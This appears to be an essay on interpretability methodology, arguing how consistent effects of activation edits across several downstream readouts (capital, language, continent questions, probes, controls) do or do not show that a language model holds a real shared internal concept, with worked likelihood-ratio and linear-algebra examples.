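# Consistent effects across many downstream uses as evidence that an internal concept is real

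## Internal concepts, edits and readouts

Interpretability is the study of which parts of a trained neural network hold which information, and what the network does with it. Researchers often conclude that a language model has an *internal concept* of something, such as France. They mean that a variable inside the network carries information about France, and that later computation uses it as information about France. The usual evidence is that changing the supposed concept changes the model's behaviour.

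In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 study from the AI company Anthropic, researchers replaced the concept "France" with "China" inside the model Claude and asked for the country's capital, language and continent. They made the same replacement each time, and Claude gave the correct answers for China even though the questions still contained the word "France".

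If the researchers had asked only about the capital, a change from Paris to Beijing would show that the replacement affects that answer, but a crude push towards the word "Beijing", with no country involved, would produce the same change. That push would not turn French into Chinese or Europe into Asia, so three correct changes look like better evidence for a concept of a country than one does. It is less obvious how much better, because the replacement may have contained separate parts for "Beijing", "Chinese" and "Asia", each of which changed its own answer.

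An *edit*, or intervention, is any deliberate change researchers make to a network's activations (the numbers it computes on a given input) or weights (the numbers it keeps from training) to test what those numbers do. A *readout* is anything downstream in which they can measure the edit's effect, whether an answer, a task, a behaviour, or a single component of the network.

### How a transformer carries information

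Nearly all current language models are transformers. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a long list of numbers, a vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe what follows as communication over a shared channel. At every token position the model keeps one vector, the *residual stream*. Each layer computes something from that vector and adds its result back in. After L layers the stream at a given position is

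x_L = x_0 + o_1 + o_2 + … + o_L,

where x_0 is the token's initial vector and o_1 to o_L are the outputs of the layers. Because layers only add, information from an early layer stays in the stream until some later layer actively subtracts it.

A layer has two kinds of parts. Its multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on one position at a time. Its *attention heads* copy information from one position to another. In "The capital of France is", the model predicts the next word at the position of "is", so something about France has to get there from the position of "France", one token earlier, and attention heads do the carrying. The output of a head at position i is

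W_O Σ_j A_ij W_V x_j.

Here A_ij is the attention weight from position i to position j, the matrix W_V determines what the head reads from the stream at j, and the matrix W_O determines how the head writes it at i. Which positions a head attends to is separate from what it copies from them.

A single head handles only a small part of the stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions out of what can be tens of thousands in a large model. If a researcher adds a vector v to the stream at position j and the attention pattern stays fixed, what the head takes from that position changes by W_V v. This product will be large for some heads and close to zero for others, which the edit will barely affect. A single change to the stream is therefore available to every later layer, but some layers may not respond to it.

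Many pieces of information must also share the residual stream's dimensions, so an edit aimed at one can easily disturb others. Elhage and colleagues point out that at layer 25 of a 50-layer transformer, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by about a hundred to one.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by a fixed matrix, the unembedding, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are called *logits*, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities for the next token. An edit that works on the capital question should raise the logit of "Beijing" relative to that of "Paris".

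### Directions, probes and edits

A *direction* is a vector in activation space that researchers propose as the representation of a concept. The idea predates the transformer. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) discusses Word2Vec, a word model from 2013. In Word2Vec, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector whose nearest neighbour is "queen". The step from "walk" to "walked" is also parallel to the step from "swim" to "swam", which suggests that one direction represents the past tense across different verbs.

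A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives the example of training a small classifier to guess the input language of an English–French translation model from the activations of its first hidden layer. If the classifier's error is low, the activations contain information about the language, but the model may not use it.

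A probe can also perform well without showing which property it has found. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, imagine a search for the brain's response to the ripeness of apples. If the experimenters use only a variety that turns red as it ripens, they will mistake a response to colour for a response to ripeness. They would need apples that stay green when ripe to notice the mistake.

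*Steering* adds a fixed direction to the activations while the model runs, so an activation h becomes h + αv, where v is the direction and α the strength. Yetman describes a case from Othello-GPT, a small model trained on move lists from the board game Othello. Nanda and colleagues added a vector that flips one tile from "yours" to "mine", and the model's predicted moves then fitted the altered board.

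Researchers *ablate* a state by setting its activations to zero or to their average over many inputs, or by removing only the part along one direction, which changes the activation h to h − (h·v)v, where v is a unit vector in that direction. Ablating a state that seems to carry information about parts of speech should make the model worse at telling nouns from verbs. If it only makes the model worse at telling dogs from horses, as in Yetman's example, then the state does not play the role that the researchers gave it.

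*Activation patching* replaces activations from one run with activations from another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt, overwrites a chosen set of activations with the saved ones, and checks whether "Paris" becomes more likely relative to "Rome". The prompts differ only in the landmark, so any change comes from activations that deal with the landmark or with what the model recalls about it. Zeroing the same activations might also make the answer wrong, but perhaps only because they helped the model recognise English.

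The replacement of France by China is a narrower sort of patch. Put the directions for the two countries side by side as the columns of a matrix V. Multiplying the activation h by the pseudoinverse of V gives two numbers, c, which express how much "France" and how much "China" the activation contains. Exchange the two numbers, call the result σ(c), and set

h_new = h + V(σ(c) − c).

Whatever part of h is perpendicular to both directions stays exactly as it was.

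Ablation and patching test different things, though people often treat them as interchangeable. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that restoring a behaviour by patching shows that some activations are sufficient for it, whereas breaking the behaviour shows that they are necessary, and neither implies the other. Some models also have backup heads, which take over when researchers disable the head that normally performs a task. In one case that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup made up for about 70% of the loss, so the original head looked far less important than it was.

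Even without backups, ablation may not reveal that a component can flip a decision. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves for an idealised model that patching one component can flip a decision even when ablating any single component does not. In the proof's example, each ablation moves the decision by half a unit, but flipping it takes a whole unit. Patching can have a larger effect because it substitutes a different value, while ablation only removes the current one. A readout that doesn't change under one kind of edit may therefore change under another.

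### Harding's three conditions

Many things carry information without representing anything in an interesting sense, as a person's heart rate carries information about excitement. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, takes three conditions from the philosophy of cognitive science that are meant to identify something stronger, and proposes a test for each. The state must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible, at least in principle, for the state to be wrong.

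Probes provide evidence about the information condition. The information that activations h carry about a property Z is I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h), the uncertainty about Z minus the uncertainty that remains once h is known. A probe's expected error, measured as cross-entropy, is at least H(Z | h), so subtracting that error from H(Z) gives a lower bound on the information. When the error is high, this bound guarantees very little, since a better probe might have succeeded.

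Ablation provides evidence about whether a model uses the information it encodes. Harding's strict version requires that the edit make every plausible probe for the property less certain, that it leave probes for other properties roughly unchanged, and that the model's output then get worse. For example, the language model BERT prefers "waves" to "wave" when it fills the gap in "The man with the children [MASK] at us". Researchers might remove what seems to be the information about singular and plural and find, as they predicted, that the preference disappears. But the edit may also have scrambled the model's information about the sentence's grammatical structure, and that alone could have destroyed the preference. An edit's *selectivity* is the degree to which it preserves what should not change according to the concept. Unless researchers check selectivity, a predicted effect may have come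 about for the wrong reason.

Testing for error requires an edit that puts in the correct value, which steering or patching can approximate. In Harding's invented example, BERT rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, supposedly because it takes "waltzes" for a verb. The test is to shift the activation towards "noun" and leave the rest unchanged. If BERT then rates the sentence as more likely to be grammatical, the explanation passes this test. Harding notes that patching from another sentence is an imperfect substitute, because it shows the effect of the other sentence's state, which may differ from the effect of the correct state for this one.

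Harding offers these conditions as building blocks for a theory, not as a definition. Yetman would drop the condition about error, because failure need not come from a faulty representation. Someone who holds an accurate map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost. Yetman's point seems right, but Harding's test is still informative when correcting a state repairs the output.

Yetman's other, more serious objection is that Harding's conditions apply to one task at a time. Yetman argues that a representation should help to explain behaviour across all the tasks to which its content is relevant. A map of Toronto, for example, explains how its owner gets between any two points in the city, not just from Union Station to the Eaton Centre. If a state inside a model counts as "France" for the capital question, and nobody has tested it on other tasks, we don't yet know whether it has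 this wider explanatory power.

### Three senses of "real"

Some disagreements about whether a concept is real come from people meaning different things by "real". In the weakest sense, a concept is real if a probe can decode it from the activations. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) further distinguishes information that is merely present from information in a format that later processing could exploit. For example, the signals leaving the retina carry information about which object a person is looking at, but a linear probe could extract it only after a lot more processing. Even information in a usable format may have no effect on what the system does.

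A concept is real in a stronger sense if some behaviour depends on it. Baker and colleagues treat this as a separate level, where evidence has to come from the state's effects. For a language model, that evidence comes mostly from edits, and one well-controlled edit with one readout can be enough.

The remaining sense is that one variable serves many uses. Anthropic says that once "France" is active in Claude, the model can recall the capital, the currency or the continent. On this picture, the model uses the same "France" for capitals and currencies rather than a separate one for each. Agreement across readouts is supposed to be evidence for this sharing, but whether it is, and how strong, is disputed.

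Requiring several computations to share a concept is a demanding test, and a concept that only one computation uses can still be real in the sense that behaviour depends on it. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude a short passage broken into lines of similar length. When they asked for the length of a line, Claude answered 46, and an edit that turned counts in the forties into counts in the sixties changed the answer to 65. The same edit did not move the line breaks when they asked Claude to continue the passage. Breaking lines at the right column must depend on some running count of characters, but that count does not run through the variable that the researchers edited.

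## Why agreement across readouts should count

If the line breaks had moved together with the line length that Claude reported, most people would have taken this as a sign that one count serves both purposes. This reasoning is much older than neural networks. Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, calls a thing *robust* if people can detect it in several independent ways, and treats robustness as a criterion for what is real. For example, people can see and feel the edges of a table in the same place, and an illusion would have to deceive both senses in exactly the same way.

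If m independent methods are each wrong with probability p, they are all wrong with probability p^m. Four such methods, each wrong one time in five, are all wrong only once in 625 cases. Wimsatt contrasts this with a chain of reasoning, in which every step has to be correct. A four-step argument with the same error rate per step is free of errors with probability 0.8^4, or about 41%.

In an edit experiment, the readouts correspond to the senses. Questions about the capital and the continent are two ways to detect whether an edit has changed the model's variable for the country, if it has one. But unlike sight and touch, which use different organs, both questions depend on the same edit, so a flaw in the edit can affect both answers.

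Wimsatt describes a case in biology where apparent independence misled a whole field. Group selection is natural selection that acts on whole groups of organisms. The biologist Michael Wade surveyed twelve mathematical models of it, and almost all implied that it should rarely matter. Yet in Wade's own experiments with flour beetles, group selection often overpowered individual selection working in the opposite direction. The models came from different biologists, some sympathetic to group selection, and most of their simplifying assumptions differed. But every model made at least three of the same five unrealistic assumptions, and five models made all five. Each of these assumptions strongly biased the models against group selection, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than it seemed.

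### Convergence and discrimination

Psychologists had the same problem with personality tests. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, point out that every test score reflects both the trait and the method of measuring it. In a 1937 study of animal drives, hunger and thirst correlated at 0.87 when the experimenter measured both with an activity wheel, about as high as each measure's correlation with itself on a retest. Hunger measured with the wheel correlated at only 0.48 with hunger measured with an obstruction box. Evidently, much of the variation in the wheel scores came from the method rather than the drive.

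Campbell and Fiske therefore ask researchers to measure at least two traits, each by at least two methods. Different measures of one trait should agree, which they call *convergent validity*. These measures should also agree with each other more than with measures of other traits, which they call *discriminant validity*. A test of "social intelligence" from the 1930s lacked discriminant validity, so it gave no evidence of a separate trait. Its subtests for memory, comprehension and vocabulary correlated with each other at 0.23 to 0.31, but at 0.29 to 0.40 with subtests of ordinary mental alertness that used a different format.

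For edits, a coherent effect corresponds to convergent validity, and selectivity covers part of discriminant validity. Researchers also need to check whether a direction named after one concept behaves like a direction for another. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) compares directions for an argument's logical validity with directions for the plausibility of its content. In the layers where steering worked well for both, the two directions pointed in much the same way, while directions for unrelated concepts did not. Someone who steered "validity" and saw several tasks change as predicted could have found a direction that matters but misidentified what it represents.

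*A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar overlap between "what is good" and "what is true". Steering along a single axis that encoded both changed models' judgements across tasks, including a separate sentiment task. These wide effects are some evidence for a shared variable, but poor evidence that the variable is truth.

Testing a concept on more tasks sometimes corrects its label. False-belief tasks test whether a model can keep track of what someone wrongly believes. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (2026) also derived directions from photographs that no longer matched the scene and from outdated copies of a program's state. These directions shifted answers about beliefs 75% to 111% as much as directions derived from the belief tasks did. This is good evidence for a shared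 variable, but the variable seems to represent any mismatch between a record and the world, including false beliefs. Testing only beliefs would have led to too narrow a label. Campbell and Fiske add that researchers can distinguish a trait only from the other traits they have measured.

### Uniformity as a standard for beliefs

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose related standards for what counts as a language model's belief. They look for an internal representation of truth that is accurate where the model should know the answer, coherent across rephrasings and logical combinations, uniform across subjects, and used by the model to produce its output. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

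*Uniformity* means that one decoding scheme recovers truth across different subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein would say a model used a different scheme for some subjects even if it only reversed the direction along the same line. Uniformity can range from a single truth direction for every sentence to no consistent direction even within a narrow subject. They expect real models to fall in between. As weak evidence against strong uniformity, they cite Marks and Tegmark's finding that the truth direction seemed to differ between positively and negatively phrased statements about cities.

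Wimsatt wants agreement because it is a sign that something exists, while Herrmann and Levinstein want it largely because it makes a representation useful. With a uniform representation, researchers could find out what a model believes on subjects where they don't know the right answer. They say a model that tracked truth piecemeal would still have beliefs "in some sense", but no single representation of truth.

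Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, have since applied all four standards to language models. Training probes on diverse data yielded truth directions that were consistent across domains, and steering along these directions reliably changed behaviour. Coherence was only moderate. The uniformity result is encouraging, though training on many domains favours directions that work in many domains. Transfer from a single training domain would be more surprising, and therefore stronger evidence.

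What researchers vary also matters. Emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 work across different speakers and stories. Zare (2026) argues in *Functional Emotion Without Character* that this shows the directions generalise over who has the emotion, and that nobody has yet established uniformity across subjects.

### Reusable concepts that the classifier ignored

Uniformity concerns what researchers can read from a network, which may differ from what the network uses. Lovering and Pavlick (2022) found a clear case of this in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*. They based their tests on the philosopher Jerry Fodor's theory of concepts, which requires "oval" to be the same concept wherever it occurs, to be separable from the concepts it combines with, and to have effects.

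The images showed simple shapes in 18 classes with invented names such as "dax". Each class combined one of three layouts (horizontal, vertical or ring), one of three shapes (rectangle, oval or polygon) and a clean or fuzzy outline. Five image networks turned the images into vectors, and a linear classifier predicted the class from each vector.

Lovering and Pavlick tested reuse by training probes for the eight basic concepts on some classes and trying them on others. For example, a probe might be trained to detect "vertical" in ovals and then tested on rectangles. Accuracy on the new classes was around 75% even when the probe for each concept was trained on a single class, and higher when the training classes were more varied. Guessing would give 33% for layout and shape and 50% for outline.

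They then tested modularity by removing the direction that best separated one set of concepts, such as the three layouts. After this, probes mostly couldn't detect the layout but could still detect the shape and outline, although in the harder training condition the removal sometimes impaired detection of other concepts too.

If the classifier had relied on the same information as the probes, removing the layout should have made it confuse classes that differ only in layout. But in all five networks, the classifier still got the layout right far more often than chance. When Lovering and Pavlick removed more directions, the classifier got worse at everything, including the features they meant to keep.

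Two explanations remain open. The networks may represent a combination such as "oval and horizontal" as a separate concept, alongside its parts, and the classifier may use only the combination. Or the removal may have been inadequate, because it took out only linear information and only at the network's final output. Either way, the probes' success across contexts did not establish that the classifier used the information they detected. Any set of readouts made up only of probes has this weakness, however many it includes.

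### What four hits are worth

How much should several successful readouts raise confidence in a shared variable? Suppose there are four, and each moves as predicted with probability 0.8 if they all read one variable and 0.2 if no such variable exists. These numbers are invented for illustration. A hit is then four times as likely if there is a shared variable, and a miss is a quarter as likely. These factors are *likelihood ratios*, and multiplying the prior odds by them gives the new odds. If the readouts are independent under each hypothesis, the ratios multiply:

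- four hits: 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256
- three hits and a miss: 4 × 4 × 4 × ¼ = 16

Someone who began by giving the shared variable a 20% chance would give it more than 98% after four hits.

Now suppose that, if there is no shared variable, there is a 10% chance of some artefact that moves all four readouts as predicted. A general push towards words associated with China might be one. Without a shared variable, the probability of four hits is now

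0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2^4 ≈ 0.101.

With a shared variable, it is still 0.8^4 ≈ 0.410. The ratio has fallen from 256 to about 4, so the same person would now be at roughly even odds.

Adding readouts does not solve the problem. For n hits out of n, the ratio is

0.8^n / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2^n).

The numerator can never exceed 1 and the denominator is always more than 0.1, so the ratio can never reach 10. With these numbers it peaks at 4.8 for three readouts and then declines, because a real variable sometimes fails to move a readout, while this artefact always moves every one. Eleven hits out of eleven would slightly favour the artefact. Three hits and a miss would give a ratio of about 18, higher than for four hits out of four, because the miss rules the artefact out. Real artefacts sometimes miss too, so a miss is not a result to hope for, but a perfect record is weaker evidence than it seems.

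A readout is much more useful if the artefact and the shared variable should affect it differently. Suppose the researchers add a control question about Germany, whose answer ought to stay the same when they replace France with China. Suppose also that the answer does stay the same with probability 0.8 in general, but only 0.1 if the artefact is present. Four hits and an unchanged control then give a ratio of about 29, which no number of further hits could reach. This is why Campbell and Fiske's discriminant validity matters so much.

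Independence therefore matters more than the number of readouts. Two hits with no artefact in common give a ratio of 16, more than any number of hits can give if they all share this artefact. Asking for the capital in ten wordings is closer to repeating one readout than to using ten. Campbell and Fiske treat independence as a matter of degree and consider agreement between two clearly distinct methods a satisfactory minimum.

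Philosophers disagree about whether probabilistic independence is the right way to describe what makes evidence diverse. Schupbach's *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence* argues that it is not, and favours an eliminative account, on which diversity matters because it helps rule out rival explanations. Harris's *Robustness Reexamined* (2025) finds limits to explanatory accounts of this kind when the agreeing results come from theoretical models. The dispute makes little difference to the Germany example, because on either view the control question is valuable and a tenth wording of the capital question adds little.

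Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recommend working out such differences explicitly. Because one effect of an edit can fit several accounts of what a component does, researchers should derive from each account which downstream quantities should change, how they should change, and which should stay roughly the same.

### Joint success and average success

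An average success rate can conceal whether any single edit had a coherent effect. Suppose researchers make 100 country swaps and ask four questions after each one, about the capital, language, continent and currency. Each question comes out as predicted after 80 of the swaps, so the average success rate is 80%. The joint success rate, which is the share of swaps that change all four answers correctly, depends on where the failures fall:

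| Where the failures fall | Average success | Joint success |
|---|---|---|
| The same 20 swaps fail on every question | 80% | 80% |
| Each question fails independently | 80% | about 41% |
| No swap fails on more than one question | 80% | 20% |

If each of n readouts succeeds at rate p, the rate at which all n succeed together can be as high as p and as low as 1 − n(1 − p), or zero if that is negative. For example, swaps could succeed 75% of the time on each of four questions without any single swap succeeding on all four.

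The argument from agreement depends on joint success because the shared-variable explanation is about what a single edit does. If a swap changes the country variable, all the answers should tend to change with it, and if it misses the variable, none should. Successes should therefore bunch together in the same swaps. On the separate-parts explanation, the part of the edit that produces "Beijing" can work while the part that produces "Asia" fails. If the parts succeed or fail independently, the joint success rate will be close to the product of the separate success rates. The average success rate can be the same under both explanations, so researchers should report joint success next to that product. Bunching alone does not prove there is a shared variable, since some edits may be stronger than others and move every part at once.

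In a real example from Campbell and Fiske's data, staff and teammates rated a group of clinical psychologists on 22 personality traits, and the psychologists also rated themselves. For each pair of rating sources, Campbell and Fiske checked whether agreement about a trait was clearly higher than that trait's correlations with other traits. In the three comparisons, 21, 18 and 17 traits passed, an average of 85%. Only 13 traits, or 59%, passed all three, which is about as many as would be expected if failures in the three comparisons were independent.

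Lovering and Pavlick found the same difference on individual images. At each layer, they compared a classifier for the whole class with the combined answers of the probes for layout, shape and outline. The error rates were similar, as expected if the classifier relied on the same parts. But in most of the networks, the two made different mistakes on individual images until the final layer. Lovering and Pavlick call this inconclusive, because when a classifier and a probe share an unclear representation, their outputs might be little more than guesses, which could differ.

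### Why a named answer counts for more

A successful prediction is stronger evidence for a concept the less likely that success would be without it. If researchers predict only that some score will go up, a random disturbance has about an even chance of producing that result. If the prediction would succeed 80% of the time when the concept is real, each success gives a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and four successes together give less than 7. Even if the prediction always succeeded when the concept is real, the ratio would be no more than 2 per success.

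The prediction "Beijing" is much riskier. If the edit merely damaged the model so that it named a capital at random, the chance of "Beijing" would be around one in 200, and a single correct answer would have a likelihood ratio of 160. "Asia" is a weaker prediction, with a ratio of 5.6, because there are only seven continents. These ratios apply only when the alternative explanation is random damage. If the alternative is that the edit pushed the model towards words associated with China, the answer "Beijing" might provide no evidence.

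Beliefs are harder to test in this way than grammar. Herrmann and Levinstein note that if researchers change a model's representation of "People" from plural to singular, the model should prefer "is" to "are". The effect of changing a belief depends on the model's other states and on its aims, if it has any. A model that tries to deceive people benefits from true beliefs as much as an honest one does. Researchers can make a model represent truths as falsehoods and check whether its performance gets worse, but many other kinds of damage would also make it worse. They can make sharper predictions by implanting one particular false belief and asking what follows from it.

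### Concepts with a limited range

One objection is that this standard is too strict, since a network can have a real concept that it uses only in certain contexts. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), which examines how models represent the relation between a concept and its broader category, provides good evidence that this happens. In Llama 3.1 8B, representations estimated in one domain could often be used to decode the category in another. Edits based on those representations worked much less well outside their original domain, and for some pairs of domains they almost never worked.

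Truth may be similar. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) separated a truth direction that held across domains from directions specific to particular domains. Steering along the specific directions made models more confident in correct answers relative to incorrect ones, while steering along the general direction made performance slightly worse. There was therefore less evidence that the models used the general direction, even though it held across the most domains.

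A failure in another context therefore counts only against the claim that the concept's range includes that context. Campbell and Fiske similarly say that when two measures of a trait disagree, both measures may be bad, one may measure something else, or the trait may not be a "functional unity". For Wimsatt, too, the method includes finding where a result stops holding and explaining why.

*Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) examines attention heads that a model needed for its task. The researchers could decode the relevant information from the heads, and restoring the heads' activations repaired the model's performance on the same prompt. But transplanting the heads' state into a different prompt did not cleanly transfer the computation. The results are evidence that the heads matter on the original prompts, but they do not show that the heads hold a state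 that would do the same job in any prompt.

Researchers who excuse misses because the concept may be local have to discount their hits for the same reason. Suppose, using the earlier invented numbers without the artefact, that they are only 50% confident that each readout falls within the concept's range. Outside that range, a readout moves as predicted with probability 0.2, just as it would if there were no concept. A miss then has a ratio of 0.5/0.8, or about 0.6, which is much less damaging than the earlier 0.25. But a hit has a ratio of only 0.5/0.2, or 2.5, so four hits give a combined ratio of about 39 instead of 256.

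Agreement across readouts counts for more when researchers specify a concept's range before they run the experiment. If they predict that changing the concept will affect answers about geography but not about cooking, both kinds of question test the claim. Setting the range after seeing which readouts changed would let them fit the concept to any result. For example, if they narrow the range of "France" to the question about its capital, they can predict nothing beyond the change from Paris to Beijing that they have already seen.

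## How one edit can move many readouts without a shared concept

Suppose that each readout depends on an activation h only through a dot product, so that readout i has the value w_i·h for some vector w_i. Adding an edit d to the activation changes that value by

w_i·(h + d) − w_i·h = w_i·d.

In a real model, later layers transform the activation non-linearly. The linear approximation is still reasonable for a small edit, with w_i as the gradient of a logit, and it is enough to show how several answers can change together without a shared concept.

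Suppose an activation has three coordinates. In a network with separate readouts, the capital readout uses the first coordinate, the language readout the second and the continent readout the third, so the readout vectors are (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1). The edit d = (1,1,1) shifts all three readouts by 1, although they use different coordinates. In a network with a shared variable, all three readouts use the first coordinate, and the same edit again shifts each of them by 1. The two networks respond identically to d, but the edit (1,0,0) would distinguish them, because it moves only the capital readout in the first network and all three readouts in the second.

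Researchers can easily end up with an edit like (1,1,1). They often get a direction for China by averaging a model's activations over texts about China and subtracting the average over texts about France. Texts about China mention Beijing, Chinese and Asia more often than texts about France do. If the model stores these separately, the difference will contain all of them.

### Fitting an edit to its readouts

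Optimisation can produce the same kind of bundle. Stack the vectors of n readouts as the rows of a matrix W, so that Wd lists the shifts an edit d causes, and let t be any list of shifts somebody would like to see. If the rows are linearly independent, the matrix WWᵀ has an inverse, and the edit

d = Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹t

causes exactly those shifts, since Wd = WWᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹t = t. It is also the shortest edit that does so.

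The readouts can even be quite similar. With the vectors (1,0,0) and (1,1,0), which are 45 degrees apart, the formula gives d = (1,−2,0) as the edit that raises the first readout by 1 and lowers the second by 1. An activation with 4,096 dimensions has room for hundreds of unrelated readouts, and in the linear model one edit can move all of them to order. (In a real network the required edit may be so large that the approximation breaks down.)

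Agreement among the readouts that researchers used to build an edit is therefore no evidence for a concept, because they could have produced that agreement with or without one. They need to test the edit on *held-out readouts*, which played no part in building it. For example, we can add a fourth coordinate and a currency question that depends on it. An edit fitted to the other three questions is (1,1,1,0), which does not change the currency answer. If all four questions instead depend on one shared variable, an edit fitted to three of them will change the fourth answer too.

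A held-out readout also has to differ enough from the fitted ones to test for a shared concept. If its vector is a weighted sum of theirs, Σ a_i w_i, then it shifts by Σ a_i t_i whether or not the network has such a concept. The vector for a reworded version of the capital question is probably close to such a sum.

Testing an edit on held-out readouts gives weaker evidence of a shared concept when the edit was made by averaging over texts. Texts about China also mention the yuan, so the edit may contain a separate part for the currency even if the currency readout was held out. Researchers have to separate the edit into its components to find out.

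### Splitting the edit

Write the edit as a sum of parts, d = d_1 + … + d_k, apply each part on its own, and record how far part j moves readout i. In the linear model this effect is M_ij = w_i·d_j. If every readout reads the same variable u, only with different strengths a_i, then w_i = a_i u and

M_ij = a_i (u·d_j).

Every row of the table is then a multiple of a single row, which is what it means for a table to have *rank one*. Splitting (1,1,1) into its three coordinates gives:

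| Network | Readout | (1,0,0) | (0,1,0) | (0,0,1) | Whole edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate readouts | Capital | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| | Language | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| | Continent | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Shared variable | Capital | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| | Language | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| | Continent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last column is the same for both networks, but the parts give a table of rank three for the network with separate readouts and rank one for the network with the shared variable.

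The result depends heavily on how researchers split the edit into parts. Two identical halves, (½,½,½) and (½,½,½), give a rank-one table in any network. The parts should be ones that could affect the readouts differently if the separate-parts explanation were true, such as the components of the China edit along directions for "Beijing" and "Asia", plus whatever is left over. Measured tables also contain noise, so researchers need to check how much of the table a rank-one approximation accounts for. Other attention heads may distort the table further by compensating for one part of an edit and not for another.

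The rank also does not establish what the readouts share. If an edit just makes the model worse at everything, the answers to three questions may all change in proportion to that damage, which would give a rank of one without a shared concept. A real concept, meanwhile, may need several dimensions, in which case the rank should be above one but well below the number of readouts.

### Answers already in the edit

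*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* includes an experiment that shows why the parts matter. The researchers derived a direction for each parent category, such as "part of France". To make the model treat a place as part of another country, they subtracted the old country's direction from the model's activations for the place name and added the new country's direction. They then asked the model separately about the place's country, region and continent.

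In Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers edited only the link to the country. When an edit should have changed the country, region and continent, the country changed in 30% of cases, the region in 56% and the continent in 63%. When only the country should have changed, the region and continent each stayed correct in 85% of cases. The effect appears coherent because the higher levels often changed when they should have, even though the researchers didn't edit them directly.

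However, the continent changed more often than the country did. All three figures cover the same places, so in at least 33% of cases the continent changed and the country did not. This would not happen if the model worked out the continent from the altered country. A likelier explanation is that the "part of France" direction already contains a "Europe" component, which changes the continent independently. Another possibility is that the success criterion was easier to meet for continents than for countries, since an edit counted as a success whenever the new label scored above the old one. Repeating the test with the "Europe" component removed from the edit would help to decide between these explanations.

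*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* does not claim that the change spreads step by step from country to continent, and these figures support that caution.

### Pushing a word

An edit may also raise the probability of an output word regardless of the question. The control question about Germany helps detect this, and so do questions whose correct answers are different words, provided the edit doesn't contain all of those words.

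*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) sets out a stricter standard for steering. A direction for Paris, for example, must raise the log-probability of words related to Paris relative to words related to Tokyo. A direction for Tokyo must do the reverse, and random directions must have neither effect. The researchers also scale the steering strength to the length of the model's activation, because a change of fixed size may be large relative to the activations of one model and trivial in another.

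These controls rule out an edit that makes all city names more likely, but not one that only promotes words related to Paris, because the measurement uses neutral prompts and tests for those words. A direction could pass and still be useless for answering which river flows through the city.

### Damage

An edit that disrupts the model in general will change its answers, some of them in the predicted direction by chance. The usual control is to edit along a random direction of the same length. In the study of hierarchical concepts, edits along the derived directions made the new parent category score above the old one 56% of the time in Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over five domains. Random directions did so 0.14% of the time. In the other three models, the derived directions succeeded 35% to 57% of the time, and random ones 0.12% to 1.36%.

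The failures are also evidence against damage to the model. When an answer didn't change as it should have, the original answer was still the model's top choice 83% of the time, and damage would have scattered the answers more.

So disruption does not explain the successes, but the edits were not clean either. The researchers also applied each edit to inputs from a third category, which it should have left alone. After an edit from France to Germany, for instance, a Spanish city should still be in Spain. All of these inputs had correct answers beforehand, and 21% of them became wrong. Two simpler ways of deriving directions had fewer side effects, but also fewer successes:

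| How the direction was derived | Success | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Learned map from child to parent | 56% | 21% |
| Linear classifier | 35% | 19% |
| Average activation per category | 16% | 6% |

The learned map and the plain average both achieved about 2.7 successes per side effect, so part of the learned map's advantage may be that its edits affect everything more strongly.

Some of the 21% may reflect the concept rather than damage from the edit. The edit subtracts "France" and adds "Germany" regardless of the input, so a real country variable in the activations for Madrid would also move towards Germany. If the wrong answers are mostly "Germany", they are evidence that the direction represents the country, whereas a mixture of countries would mean the edit is doing damage. The exchange of coordinates that Anthropic used for France and China mostly avoids this ambiguity, because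 it changes little in an activation that contains little of either country.

Random directions are a limited control. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has only about 1/64 of its length along any given direction, so it tests whether the size of an edit alone could explain an effect, but gives little evidence about whether a neighbouring concept would have worked as well. A direction for another country is a harder test. Random directions can also have effects of their own. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which steered models between Chinese and English, random pushes moved some of the larger Qwen models substantially towards English. The derived directions still worked better in every comparison, but the researchers conclude that an effect has to be judged against a model's background sensitivity, which may not be zero.

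### Activations the model never produces

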